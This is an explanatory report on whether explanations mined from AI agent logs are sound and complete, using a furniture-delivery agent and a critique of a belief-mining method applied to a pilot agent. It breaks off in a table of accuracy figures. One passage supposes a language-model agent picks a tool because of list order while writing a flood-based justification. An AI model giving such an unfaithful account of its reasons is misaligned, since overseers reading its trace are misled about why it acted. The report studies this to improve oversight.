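# Soundness and completeness of explanations drawn from AI agent logs, and the ground truth for an agent's reasons

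## Agents, logs and explanations

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions in surroundings it can observe and change. Most agents keep a log of what they do. When an action surprises people or does damage, they consult the log to try to work out why the agent took it. Their explanation is sound if everything it cites was a reason for the action, and complete if it includes every belief that enabled the action. Judging either requires independent knowledge of the true reason, which researchers call the ground truth. For many agents, it is unclear where that knowledge could come from.

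This report uses an invented example throughout. A furniture shop has an agent that arranges deliveries. At 9:05 on a Tuesday, the agent books a lamp onto a freight train. The manager had expected a van and wants to know why the agent booked a train. The coast road was flooded that morning, which could explain the booking, but whether it does depends on how the agent works.

### From beliefs or text to an action

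A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on practical reasoning. In the account that de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan (2020), in *BDI Agent Architectures*, give of it, beliefs are the agent's information about its environment, other agents and itself. Desires, or goals, are states of affairs to achieve, and intentions are commitments to achieving particular goals. The programmer also supplies a library of plan-rules. Each rule has a trigger, which makes it relevant, a context condition, which is a test on the agent's beliefs that must pass before the agent may use the plan, and a list of steps. Suppose the shop's agent has two:

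- Rail rule. Trigger: a new goal to deliver an item. Context condition: the rail depot is open and the item weighs under 20 kg. Steps: book the train, notify the customer.
- Van rule. Trigger: a new goal to deliver an item. Context condition: the coast road is not flooded. Steps: book the van, notify the customer.

An interpreter runs the agent in a loop. On each pass it collects new events, updates the beliefs from what the agent has perceived, selects plans for the new events, and executes the next step of a plan the agent has committed to. On the Tuesday in question, the agent adds the beliefs that the depot is open (9:00), that the lamp weighs 12 kg (9:01), and that the coast road is flooded (9:02). The goal of delivering the lamp arrives at 9:05. Suppose the interpreter tries the rules in the order the programmer wrote them and takes the first whose context condition passes. The rail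 rule passes, its plan becomes an intention, and the agent books the train. The interpreter never reaches the van rule, so it never consults the belief about the flood. The enabling beliefs, those the agent had to hold to take this action, are the ones about the depot and the weight.

The lecture slides *BDI Agents and AgentSpeak(L)*, which present one of the standard BDI languages, require the context to follow logically from the agent's current beliefs. De Silva and colleagues explain that many of these languages store only positive facts and treat "not flooded" as believed whenever "flooded" is missing from the store. If the shop's agent had sent a heavy wardrobe by van on a dry day, the van rule would have passed the test because "flooded" was missing, and someone reading a log of added beliefs would find no entry for that.

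A language-model agent has no such store or plan library. It is built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation piece by piece. An ordinary program, called the scaffold, assembles the text the model receives at each step. This text goes into the model's context window and usually includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model may first write out reasoning, called its chain of thought. It then writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again.

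Suppose an agent of this sort books transport for the lamp. At 9:05, its context window holds the request, the depot's opening hours, the lamp's weight, a weather report that mentions the flood, and descriptions of two booking tools, with rail listed before van. The model writes that the coast road is flooded and that rail is therefore safer, and it calls the rail tool. This process has no equivalent of a context condition, because all of the text goes through the same network and no rule picks out the two or three facts on which the booking depended.

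### What the logs contain

*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes the typical arrangement for BDI agents as a behaviour log that preserves all the agent's earlier mental states and actions. On request, an algorithm searches the log and selects the beliefs and goals for the explanation. Such a log may combine two time-stamped records: a behaviour log of the actions the agent took and the plans they belonged to, and a belief log of the beliefs it added. For the lamp, the behaviour log has one line of interest, the booking at 9:05 under the rail plan, and the belief log has three. Some platforms can record more. Jason, a widely used BDI language, can attach to each belief its source and the time at which the agent came to hold it. But neither log has to contain the plan-rules, and a reader who has only the logs must infer which of the three beliefs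 mattered.

The corresponding record for a language-model agent is its trace, which lists the inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and tool results of one run in sequence. A trace is wordier than a BDI log and often seems to contain the explanation in the model's own prose. However, some providers release only a summary of the chain of thought, or none of it, and ordinary traces do not include the numerical activity inside the network that produced the words.

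### Soundness and completeness

Soundness and completeness are terms from formal logic. A deductive system is a set of rules for deriving statements. It is sound if every statement it can derive is true, and complete if it can derive every true statement. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a system that derives nothing is sound but not complete, and a system that derives every statement, including false ones, is complete but not sound.

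Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right*, applied the terms to explanations. They define soundness ("nothing but the truth") as the extent to which each component of an explanation is truthful about the underlying system, and completeness ("the whole truth") as the extent to which the explanation describes all of that system. Both are matters of degree. Their completeness covers the whole system, whereas an explanation of one action need only cover what enabled that action. In the BDI version of the lamp example, "because the depot was open" is sound but incomplete. Adding the lamp's weight makes the explanation of the action complete, because it then cites every enabling belief. Also adding the flood leaves it complete but makes it unsound.

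The researchers studied how soundness and completeness each affect the people who read explanations. They built a music recommender that first picked artists by finding listeners with similar tastes among about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm. It then picked songs with a classifier made of 100 decision trees, each of which sorts songs by features such as tempo and loudness. Seventeen people without a computer science background each received up to eight recommended songs with explanations on paper. After every song, a researcher asked them why they thought the system had chosen it. The researchers lowered soundness by explaining a simpler model than the one the recommender used, and lowered completeness by withholding information.

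| Group | Model used to explain the song | Similar listeners shown | Certainty shown | Overview of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | The actual 100-tree classifier | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One tree that approximates it | 10 | Yes | No |
| High soundness, low completeness | The actual 100-tree classifier | 5 | No | No |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A tree with a single feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

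The researchers scored each participant's understanding from 0 to 10, based on correct statements about the system minus incorrect ones. Three of the top four scores came from the group with high soundness and high completeness, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium group to do best and the fullest explanations to overwhelm people. Participants given high soundness but low completeness, who saw the true classifier with little else about the system, were among the worst at describing it. The group with high completeness and low soundness had the second-best average understanding, but also the three lowest trust ratings. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness for understanding. This result is only suggestive, because each group had four people, except the medium one, which had five, and the researchers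 describe the study as qualitative.

A less prominent finding is more relevant to logs. The researchers asked participants to rate separately how accurate the explanations were and whether they included everything important. The two ratings differed on average by only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, and participants given complete but unsound explanations rated them slightly more sound than complete. Every participant also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although all of them had a full list of its inputs. So readers are poor judges of soundness and completeness from the explanation alone, and both have to be checked another way.

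### Record, program and process

Kulesza and colleagues knew how sound their explanations were because they had built the recommender. A manager with a log is usually less able to judge soundness. An explanation such as "the lamp went by rail because the coast road was flooded" can be checked against the record, the agent's program, or the process that produced the action, and these checks can give different results.

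An explanation is faithful to the trace if, according to the log, the agent held the cited belief or received the cited text before it acted. The flood explanation passes this check for both agents. The BDI agent added the belief about the flood three minutes before the booking. The language-model agent had the weather report in its context window and wrote that the flood was its reason for choosing rail.

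The agent's program is a stricter test of an explanation, for investigators who have access to it. In the BDI case it settles the matter, because the rail rule does not mention the flood and comes before the van rule. Many investigators have no such access. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) explain agents when they can observe only the agents' actions and the states of the environment, perhaps incompletely. They note that most methods in the literature require a model of the agent or knowledge of parts of its design. Their own method builds a statistical model of what the agent tends to do in each state. A person then proposes desires that might account for the pattern, and the method measures how well each proposal fits. This can show that an agent behaves as if it wanted something, but it does not reveal the agent's program.

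Access to a language-model agent's program is of limited help. The scaffold is readable code, so one can check, for instance, whether the weather report could have reached the model before the booking. The rest of the program is the network, which consists of billions of numbers and contains no explicitly written rail rule.

The process is whatever actually produced this booking on this Tuesday, recorded or not. An explanation that agrees with it is faithful to the process. For the BDI agent, the process is close to the program, because the rules and the beliefs held at 9:05 determine what the interpreter does, unless it chooses by chance among several applicable rules. For the language-model agent, the process can differ completely from the record. Suppose the model chose rail simply because the rail tool came first in the list, and the weather report had no effect. The model would have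 booked rail on a dry day too, with a different justification before the call. The flood explanation is then faithful to the trace, including the agent's own words, but false about the process. Rereading the trace would not reveal this, since the trace would be the same if the flood had decided the matter. Removing the weather report and running the agent again, which is an intervention, might reveal it.

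### Which causes are reasons

Even a full account of the process would not settle which parts of it count as reasons. The usual vocabulary for this question comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle, who studies how people explain one another's behaviour. One reason to apply it to machines is an argument by de Graaf and Malle, reported in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so will expect explanations in the framework they use for human behaviour.

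Malle (2000), in *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, separates reasons from two other things that people cite to explain intentional actions. Reasons are the beliefs, desires and valuings (likings and attitudes) that the agent had when deciding to act and that figured in the decision, as in "Anne ignored Greg's arguments because she knew she was right." Any such explanation assumes that the agent was aware of the reason and that the reason made the action a sensible one. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, call these assumptions subjectivity and rationality. The explanation makes no sense if the explainer denies the awareness, as in "Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room, though she did not know that he had."

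The causal history of reasons consists of the factors that led to an agent's reasons, such as character, upbringing or culture. Kim failed to vote because she is lazy, but she did not think "I am lazy, therefore I shouldn't vote". Enabling factors, such as skill and opportunity, explain how the action was possible, assuming the agent intended it. Phoebe got all her work done because she drank a lot of coffee, but the coffee does not explain why she was trying to.

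In the BDI version of the lamp example, the agent's beliefs that the depot was open and that the lamp weighed 12 kg are reasons, and so is its goal of delivering the lamp. A list of enabling beliefs would leave out that goal. The fact that the programmer wrote the rail rule first belongs to the causal history. The fact that the depot was open is an enabling factor, distinct from the agent's belief that it was open. If the depot had closed without notice, the agent would still have tried to book the train for the same reason, but the booking would have failed.

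Despite its name, an enabling belief in the literature on BDI logs is a reason in Malle's sense, not an enabling factor. An enabling factor can also be a mental state, as in Malle's example that Jack finished his homework because he knew the material. Jack's knowledge explains why he succeeded but not why he intended to finish. A belief that satisfies a context condition explains the agent's intention rather than its success, since without the belief the agent would never have adopted the plan. The folk concept of intentional action also separates the two roles. *Folk Theory of Mind* (Malle, 2005) lists the belief that an action will lead to the desired outcome and the skill to perform the action as separate conditions for it.

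Language-model agents fit this scheme less well. When a BDI interpreter tests a belief against a context condition, that test can stand in for the awareness that Malle requires of a reason. But a language model can have the weather report in its context window, and mention it, without having used it to choose the booking. If the order of the tools decided the booking, the true explanation is not a reason. Malle and colleagues count "primes", stimuli in the immediate context that sway a choice without entering into the deliberation, among the causal history factors, and the order of a list of tools looks very much like a prime. The manager who asked for the agent's reason would then have to accept a causal history explanation instead.

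## Mining the beliefs behind an action from logs

An investigator who has a BDI agent's plans can read the enabling beliefs from their context conditions. Davies and Esfandiari do this in *Ex-Plan*, using the plans together with a trace. Without the plans, or where the plans leave a choice open, the investigator has to infer the beliefs from past behaviour. In *Mining and Validating Belief-Based Agent Explanations*, Alelaimat, Ghose and Dam (2023) propose a statistical method for finding what the agent must have known to perform one action rather than another. It searches the logs of many runs for beliefs that regularly appear before an action. In their slides, they also suggest applying the method to a startup's competitor, which has no accessible plan library that could be used to check the inferred beliefs.

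The method takes a behaviour log, a belief log, the plans that produced them, and a rule for updating beliefs. It mines explanations from the two logs alone, and uses the plans and the update rule to validate those explanations and fill in detail.

### Two plans for one emergency

The example in the paper is a pilot agent, written in Jason, that flies a large twin-engine jet. An engine fails during take-off. Before every take-off the pilot calculates two speeds: V1, at which it can still abort safely, and V2, at which it can safely take off. Between the two, the aircraft is too fast to stop safely and too slow to climb safely. The agent has two plans for an engine failure:

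- Stop plan. Context condition: the speed is between V1 and V2. Steps: set the throttle to idle, deploy the brakes, notify the tower.
- Go plan. Context condition: the speed is between V1 and V2. Steps: enrich the fuel mixture, increase the throttle, take up the flaps, pull the yoke, take up the landing gear, and send the tower two messages.

The two plans are always applicable at the same time, and something outside the agent's code determines which one it chooses. Alelaimat and colleagues use this case to criticize older explanation methods, which arrange an agent's goals, beliefs and actions in a tree and explain an action by citing the goal and beliefs directly above it. Suppose a trainee asks why the pilot idled the throttle on one flight and why it enriched the mixture on another. The older methods give the same explanation for both actions, that the engine had failed and the speed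 was between V1 and V2.

Alelaimat and colleagues call such explanations inaccurate, which seems too harsh, since the agent had to hold this belief to use either plan. But the belief explains stopping and going equally well, so it cannot explain why the pilot did one rather than the other.

### From two logs to one sequence

This excerpt from the pilot's behaviour log covers two flights and gives the time at which each action started:

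| Flight | Plan | Time | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2065 | Stop | 75 | Set throttle to idle |
| 2065 | Stop | 77 | Deploy brakes |
| 2065 | Stop | 80 | Notify tower |
| 2072 | Go | 1027 | Enrich mixture |
| 2072 | Go | 1029 | Increase throttle |
| 2072 | Go | 1031 | Take up flaps |
| 2072 | Go | 1033 | Pull yoke |

The belief log has these entries for the same flights:

| Time (flight 2065) | Belief added | Time (flight 2072) | Belief added |
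|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Runway dry | 1022 | Runway wet |
| 71 | Crosswind | 1023 | Headwind |
| 72 | Engine failure | 1024 | Engine failure |
| 73 | V1 = 129, V2 = 145, flaps = 15 | 1025 | V1 = 156, V2 = 166, flaps = 15 |
| 74 | Speed = 135 | 1026 | Speed = 161 |
| 76 | Thrust decelerating | 1028 | Fuel flow escalating |
| 78 | Aircraft steady | 1030 | Thrust accelerating |
| | | 1032 | Flaps = 0 |
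| | | 1034 | Liftoff |

The first step is to merge the two logs by time. On flight 2065, the beliefs from times 70 to 74 come first, then the action of idling the throttle at 75, the belief about the thrust at 76, the brake action at 77, and so on. The merged log alternates between groups of beliefs and single actions.

The second step pairs each action with its direct predecessor, the group of beliefs that entered the log after the previous action and before this one. The order of beliefs within a group does not matter. For the first action of a run, the group goes back to the start of the run. Alelaimat and colleagues also drop exact values where they can, so that a V1 of 129 and a V1 of 156 do not count as unrelated beliefs. The readings of V1, V2 and speed become one belief, that the speed is between V1 and V2.

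For flight 2065, this gives three candidate explanations. The pilot idled the throttle because the runway was dry, there was a crosswind, an engine had failed, the flaps were at 15 and the speed was between V1 and V2. It deployed the brakes because the thrust was decelerating, and it notified the tower because the aircraft was steady.

The published results contain two errors. The speed condition is reversed, with V1 above the speed and V2 below it. The pulling of the yoke at time 1033 is also explained by the liftoff, which the agent came to believe only at 1034. By the paper's definition, the direct predecessor is the belief that the flaps were at 0, from time 1032.

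### Support and confidence

One run can only supply candidates. To find out which pairings are regular, Alelaimat and colleagues use CMRules, an existing algorithm for mining sequential rules. A sequential rule X ⇒ Y connects a set of items X with a set of items Y that comes later in the same sequence. Here X is a set of beliefs, Y is an action, and each run of the agent can serve as one sequence. Fournier-Viger, Nkambou and Tseng, in *RuleGrowth* (2011), define two measures for such a rule:

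support(X ⇒ Y) = n(X before Y) / N

confidence(X ⇒ Y) = n(X before Y) / n(X)

N is the number of sequences, n(X) is the number that contain every item of X, and n(X before Y) is the number in which every item of X comes before every item of Y. Support is the share of all sequences that fit the rule, and confidence is the share of sequences containing X that fit it.

The user sets a minimum for each measure. CMRules first ignores the order of events and finds all sets of items that occur together often enough to form a rule. It then goes back to the original sequences, takes order into account, and removes the rules that fall below either minimum. Alelaimat and colleagues then keep only the rules with just beliefs on the left and a single action on the right.

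The furniture shop's agent from the earlier example can show how the measures behave. Suppose that it starts each day with no beliefs, makes one booking a day, and produces this log in a week:

| Day | Depot open | Item under 20 kg | Coast road flooded | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Yes | Yes | No | Train |
| Tuesday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Train |
| Wednesday | Yes | No | No | Van |
| Thursday | No | Yes | No | Van |
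| Friday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Train |

"Yes" means that the agent added the belief before the booking. The agent believed the depot was open on four days and booked the train on three of them. The rule "depot open ⇒ train" therefore has a support of 3/5 = 0.6 and a confidence of 3/4 = 0.75. The other rules follow in the same way:

| Beliefs (X) | Days with X | Days with X before a train booking | Support | Confidence |
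|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot open | 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Item under 20 kg | 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Coast road flooded | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Depot open, item under 20 kg | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Suppose the user asks for a support of at least 0.3 and a confidence of at least 0.9. Neither enabling belief meets both thresholds alone, but the pair does, which is the right answer. The flood also meets them, both alone and combined with either or both of the enabling beliefs. Four of the five resulting rules therefore include the flood, which the rail rule never checks for. The flood passes because it rules out the van, so on a flooded day this agent can only book a train or book nothing.

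Sequential rules are not meant to identify causes. SPMF's *Mining Sequential Rules Common to Several Sequences with the CMRules algorithm*, a manual page for an open-source data-mining library, shows the nine rules that CMRules finds in four short sequences of numbered items. They include both 2 ⇒ 3 and 3 ⇒ 2, each with a support and a confidence of 75%. Because items can recur within a sequence, a rule and its reverse can both hold regularly.

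### Confidence and necessity

In *An Introduction to Sequential Rule Mining*, Fournier-Viger explains confidence as the conditional probability P(Y|X), which here is the probability of the action Y given the belief X. For a belief to be enabling, however, the action must have zero probability without it. In a log, this means every run with the action also has the belief, or P(X|Y) = 1.

This reversed ratio gives the correct answer for the shop's week. The agent booked three trains. In all three cases it believed the depot was open and the item was light, and in two of them it also believed the road was flooded. Monday's booking, made on a dry day, alone shows that the agent does not need the flood to book a train.

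The two ratios can differ widely. Suppose the rail rule had a third condition, that the shop's account with the railway is valid. The agent holds this belief in all 100 runs of a longer log and books the train in 20 of them. The confidence of "account valid ⇒ train" is 20/100 = 0.2. This is below any reasonable minimum, so the rule would be discarded, even though the agent could not have booked the train without the belief. Confidence falls with every run in which the agent holds a necessary belief but does something else.

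Simply replacing confidence with the reversed ratio would be a mistake, however. The belief about the account scores 20/20 = 1, but so does every other belief the agent held in all 100 runs, such as the shop's address. No run lacks either belief, so we can't tell from the log which one the rule requires.

A belief whose confidence is too low on its own can still enter an explanation when it is combined with rarer beliefs. On both flights the pilot believed that an engine had failed, but it idled the throttle on only one, so the engine failure alone has a confidence of 1/2. The combination of the engine failure and the dry runway has a confidence of 1, because the dry runway occurred only on the flight where the pilot idled the throttle. The flaps setting of 15 enters the mined explanation in the same way, although neither plan tests it.

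The minimum for support causes a separate problem. A rule's support cannot exceed the fraction of runs in which its action occurs. If the agent books a train in 20 of 100 runs, no explanation of that booking can have a support above 0.2, and a minimum of 0.3 removes all of them, right or wrong. Alelaimat and colleagues note that rules about infrequent events need a low minimum, and that lowering it makes the mined explanations less precise. This matters because the actions people want explained are often ones the agent rarely takes.

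### Rebuilding what the agent believed

A belief log of this kind records a belief only when the agent adds it. When the pilot deployed the brakes at time 77, it presumably still believed that the runway was dry, but the last entry about the runway is from time 70. To work out everything the agent believed at time 77, an investigator has to carry old beliefs forward and drop those that newer ones contradict.

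Alelaimat and colleagues do this with a state update operator, written ⊕. It combines an old belief state s with a set of new beliefs n, given some background knowledge KB, which is a list of rules about what can be true together. The result s ⊕ n contains every set n ∪ s′ that meets three conditions:

- s′ is a part of s;
- s′, n and KB are consistent with one another;
- no larger part of s that includes s′ would also be consistent with n and KB.

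The operator thus keeps all of the new beliefs and as many of the old ones as will fit. If nothing conflicts, it keeps everything. For the stop plan on flight 2065, it produces the following:

| Action | Beliefs added since the previous action | Earlier beliefs carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| Set throttle to idle | Runway dry, crosswind, engine failure, flaps = 15, speed between V1 and V2 | None |
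| Deploy brakes | Thrust decelerating | All five of the above |
| Notify tower | Aircraft steady | All six of the above |

On flight 2072, the agent believed from time 1025 that the flaps were at 15, and at 1032 it added the belief that they were at 0. If KB contains the rule that the flaps have only one setting at a time, the operator removes the belief about the old setting and keeps all the other beliefs, including those about the wet runway and the headwind.

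Sometimes there is more than one way to restore consistency. Alelaimat and colleagues give an example with three statements: r, there is an engine failure; d, the thrust is accelerating; and q, the aircraft is ascending. The background knowledge is

r → ¬(d ∧ q)

which means that after an engine failure, d and q cannot both be true. The agent believes d and q, and then learns r. Keeping both old beliefs would violate the rule. Keeping only d is consistent, and so is keeping only q. Dropping both would also be consistent, but the operator must keep as much as it can. Neither of the two remaining options contains the other, so the result is two belief states, {d, r} and {q, r}.

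In the first state, the pilot believes that the thrust is accelerating, and in the second, that the aircraft is ascending. If the pilot's next action depended on one of these beliefs, the explanation would hold in only one state. The operator keeps both states and updates each one separately, so further conflicts can multiply the number of possible states.

The operator comes from the possible worlds approach, which Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith proposed for reasoning about the effects of actions. In *Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, Winslett (1988) objects that this approach minimises changes to the description of the world, when it should minimise changes to the world itself. Her example is a living room with two air ducts. An object on a duct blocks it, and the room is stuffy if both ducts are blocked. A newspaper lies on the second duct, and a robot puts the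 television on the first.

If the initial description includes the sentence "the room is not stuffy", either the newspaper flies off its duct and the room stays fresh, or the newspaper stays and the room becomes stuffy. If the description omits that sentence, only the second result is possible, even though the missing sentence follows from the others. Similarly, the states that an investigator rebuilds from a belief log could depend on which beliefs the logging tool recorded and which it left for readers to derive.

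Winslett's alternative changes as few basic facts as possible in each situation that the description allows. Its results do not depend on the wording, but it can produce more candidates. In another of her examples, moving the television leads to six possible outcomes until she adds a preference for leaving objects where they are.

Neither approach can recover a deletion missing from the log. Suppose the shop's agent adds the belief "coast road flooded" at 9:02, deletes it at 11:00 when the water recedes, and sends a wardrobe by van at 11:30. A log that contains only additions has no entry at 11:00. No later belief contradicts the flood, so the operator carries it forward to 11:30, and the van rule's context condition could not have held in the rebuilt state.

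### Beliefs that come just before an action

The mining step assumes that beliefs logged immediately before an action can be its enabling beliefs. It also assumes that beliefs the agent has held for a long time typically do not enable that action in particular, though they may enable it along with other actions.

Similar reasoning works better for effects than for reasons. In earlier work on business processes, *Mining task post-conditions* (Santiputri, Ghose and Dam, 2017) paired records of tasks with records of changes in objects' states to learn what each task brings about. An effect often appears soon after the task that caused it, whereas an agent can hold a reason in memory for any length of time before acting on it.

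In the stop plan, for example, the mined explanation is that the pilot deployed the brakes because the thrust was decelerating. But the thrust was decelerating because the pilot had just idled the throttle. The plan contains no test between these two steps, so once the agent has adopted it, deploying the brakes simply comes next. The belief that the miner found just before the braking may be only an effect of idling the throttle.

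The message to the tower is a clearer case. The mined reason is the belief, from time 78, that the aircraft was steady. A more natural reason is the engine failure, which the agent had known about since time 72 and which triggered the whole plan. The direct-predecessor relation links the engine failure only to the throttle, the first action after it, so the explanation of the message omits it. On flight 2072 the pilot sent its two messages at times 1037 and 1038, and the belief log has no entry between them, so the second message has no direct predecessor among the beliefs and no mined explanation.

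Alelaimat and colleagues acknowledge that the first premise "can be deceptive sometimes", because the enabling beliefs of a late action can already hold before the plan starts. They recommend that the user choose the minimums for support and confidence carefully. This can help with beliefs that are among the candidates, but not with the engine failure and the message, because the pairing step separates them before the miner counts anything.

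The rebuilt belief state contains the engine failure at time 80, along with the crosswind, the flaps setting and everything else the agent had come to believe by then. An investigator who cites the whole state therefore risks giving an unsound explanation, but citing only the latest beliefs could leave the explanation incomplete.

### Two flights and several possible reasons

Alelaimat and colleagues set out to explain why the pilot stopped on one flight and continued on the other. The log excerpts offer several differences between the two flights:

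| | Flight 2065 | Flight 2072 |
|---|---|---|
| Runway | Dry | Wet |
| Wind | Crosswind | Headwind |
| Speed | 135 | 161 |
| Distance below V2 | 10 | 5 |
| Pilot's choice | Stop | Go |

Brakes work less well on a wet runway and a headwind helps an aircraft to climb, so both favour going. Flight 2072 was also only 5 short of the speed at which it could safely take off, compared with 10 on flight 2065. The pilot may have relied on one, two or all three of these facts.

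The runway was dry on one of the two flights, and the pilot idled the throttle on that flight, so the rule "runway dry ⇒ idle throttle" has a confidence of 1/1 and a support of 1/2. The rules for the crosswind and the speed of 135 have the same scores, as does every combination of the three beliefs, which makes seven rules with identical scores. Statisticians call factors confounded when they vary together in this way and the data cannot separate their effects.

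The way the investigator writes down the beliefs can hide a candidate reason. If "speed = 135" and "speed = 161" are both rewritten as "speed between V1 and V2" to make the two flights comparable, the recorded belief about speed is the same for both. The mined explanations for the two first actions then differ only in the runway and the wind. If the pilot actually decided by how close its speed was to V2, the rewriting has removed that reason from the explanations.

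A third flight could rule out some explanations. Suppose an engine fails on a dry runway in a headwind, 5 below V2, and the pilot stops. Neither the headwind nor the speed was enough to make the pilot go, so if only one of the three factors decides, it must be the runway. But all three flights also fit a rule that the pilot goes only when the runway is wet and there is a headwind. Three factors with two possible values each give eight combinations, and the pilot would have to face most or all of them before the log could rule out every wrong answer. More flights do not help if they repeat the same combinations. At an airport where the wind blows across the runway only in dry weather, the log could grow for years without separating the effect of the crosswind from that of the dry runway.

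This assumes that the log contains the deciding belief. The pilot's code does not contain the condition that settles the choice between its two plans, and the belief log may not either. If the pilot had decided based on the length of runway left, which neither log records, CMRules would still return the dry runway and the crosswind with a confidence of 1.

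## Testing mined explanations for soundness and completeness

A pattern with a confidence of 1 held throughout the log, but it may have nothing to do with why the agent acted. Alelaimat and colleagues therefore also require a mined explanation to be sound and complete. They test both conditions by comparing the explanation of an action with the belief state that the update operator rebuilds for that moment.

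### The conditions applied to the stop plan

Number the actions in a run a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Let bᵢ be the explanation that the miner found for action aᵢ, and let βᵢ be the rebuilt belief state at aᵢ. KB is the background knowledge, and ⊨ means "entails": X ⊨ Y if Y is true in every situation in which X is true. The conditions are:

- Soundness: for every run and every action aᵢ in it, βᵢ ∪ KB ⊨ b for some b among b₁, …, bᵢ.
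- Completeness: b ∪ KB ⊨ βᵢ.

Soundness requires the rebuilt beliefs, together with the background knowledge, to entail at least one of the explanations mined for the actions so far. Completeness requires the mined explanation, together with the background knowledge, to entail the whole rebuilt state. The paper does not specify which explanation b the completeness condition refers to, but the natural reading is bᵢ, the explanation of the action itself.

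In their slides, Alelaimat and colleagues describe a sound explanation as one that "is mined correctly", which they explain in the paper as meaning that the merged log contains it. This is a weaker requirement than citing only real reasons, because an explanation can match the log without matching the process that produced it.

The results below come from applying the conditions to the stop plan on flight 2065. "The five beliefs" are what the pilot believed about the runway, wind, engine, flaps and speed when it idled the throttle.

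| Action | Mined explanation | Rebuilt belief state | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set throttle to idle | The five beliefs | The five beliefs | Yes | Yes |
| Deploy brakes | Thrust decelerating | The five beliefs, thrust decelerating | Yes | No |
| Notify tower | Aircraft steady | The five beliefs, thrust decelerating, aircraft steady | Yes | No |

The explanation of the braking fails the completeness test because decelerating thrust does not entail a dry runway or a crosswind, and no plausible background rule would make it do so. The stop plan never checks for a crosswind, but the completeness condition requires an explanation to account for everything the agent believed at the time, even beliefs unrelated to the action.

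One way around this, suggested by the paper's wording, is to accumulate the mined explanations with the update operator before comparing them. The explanation of the braking then consists of the five beliefs plus the decelerating thrust, and it passes, but only because the same operator has now built both sides of the comparison from the same log entries. It would pass even if none of the six beliefs had influenced the braking.

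### Wrong explanations that pass and right ones that fail

An explanation made of the beliefs logged just before an action cannot fail the soundness test on the run it came from. The update operator always keeps the newest beliefs, so the rebuilt state must contain them.

Other runs can expose a mistaken explanation. Suppose the miner had explained the furniture shop's train bookings by the flood alone. On the Monday of the example week, the agent booked a train even though the day was dry. Monday's rebuilt state does not entail a flood, so the explanation fails. Over many runs, the condition tests much the same thing as the reversed ratio P(X|Y), because it checks that the belief was present every time the agent took the action. It also has the same weakness, in that the shop's address would pass as an explanation because the agent always believes it.

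The word "some" weakens the condition further, because it lets an action pass if the rebuilt state entails an earlier action's explanation. For example, the paper mistakenly explains pulling the yoke by the later liftoff, which the rebuilt state at that point does not entail. Pulling the yoke still passes the soundness test, because the state does entail that the thrust was accelerating, which is the explanation of the previous action, taking up the flaps.

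It would be better to test each action only against its own explanation, in which case the liftoff fails, as it should. Replacing "some" with "every" would not help, because a correct explanation of an early action would count against every later one. The explanation of the first action on that flight includes the flaps being at 15, but they were at 0 by the time the pilot pulled the yoke.

The speeds logged on flight 2065 contradict the paper's other error, the reversed speed condition, so the explanation should fail. But the paper's table of rebuilt beliefs contains the same reversed condition, so the explanation passes if it is checked against that table. In general, a mistake made while preparing the beliefs for mining will affect both the explanation and the state used to test it.

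The paper also does not specify whether an explanation must follow from every belief state when the update operator returns more than one. In the example of the accelerating thrust and the ascending aircraft, the operator returns two states, and an explanation that cites the thrust follows from only one of them.

The two conditions are hardest to satisfy together. If an action's explanation must meet both in every run where the agent takes that action, then, given the background knowledge, it must be equivalent to the rebuilt state in each of those runs. The rebuilt states must therefore be equivalent to one another, so an explanation can pass only if the agent believed the same things every time it took the action.

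The shop's agent booked trains on Monday, when it had no belief about a flood, and on Tuesday and Friday, when it believed the coast road was flooded. The correct explanation, that the depot was open and the item was light, is complete on Monday but incomplete on the other two days because it does not entail that the road was flooded. Adding the flood makes the explanation complete on Tuesday and Friday but unsound on Monday, so no explanation is both sound and complete on all three days.

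The most serious fault is that neither condition mentions the action. If the pilot had switched on the cabin lights at time 77 instead of deploying the brakes, the tests would have given the same results for "because the thrust was decelerating". Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, give a common logical definition that does include the thing to be explained. Given a theory T, a statement E explains an observation O if

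T ∪ E ⊨ O, and T ∪ E is consistent.

In the lamp example, T could be the agent's rules and its goal of delivering the lamp, and O could be the train booking. The facts that the depot was open and the lamp was light then explain the booking, but the flood alone does not.

The consistency requirement also matters, because a contradictory set of statements entails everything. If the pilot's background knowledge includes the rule that V1 is never above V2, the reversed speed condition contradicts that rule, and the misprinted explanation passes the completeness test for any belief state. Shvo and colleagues' definition would reject this explanation.

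### The accuracy figures

Alelaimat and colleagues tested their method on a synthetic log of 1,000 runs of a firefighter agent, with a library of 15 plans. They measured precision, the share of the mined explanations that were correct, and recall, the share of the actual explanations that the method found. They first varied the minimum confidence, then fixed it at 0.9 and varied the minimum support.

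The last column below adds F1, a standard combination of the two measures that the paper does not report:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Setting varied | Minimum | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1.00 | 0.895 | 0.568 | 0.69 |
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.891 | 0.639 | 0.74 |
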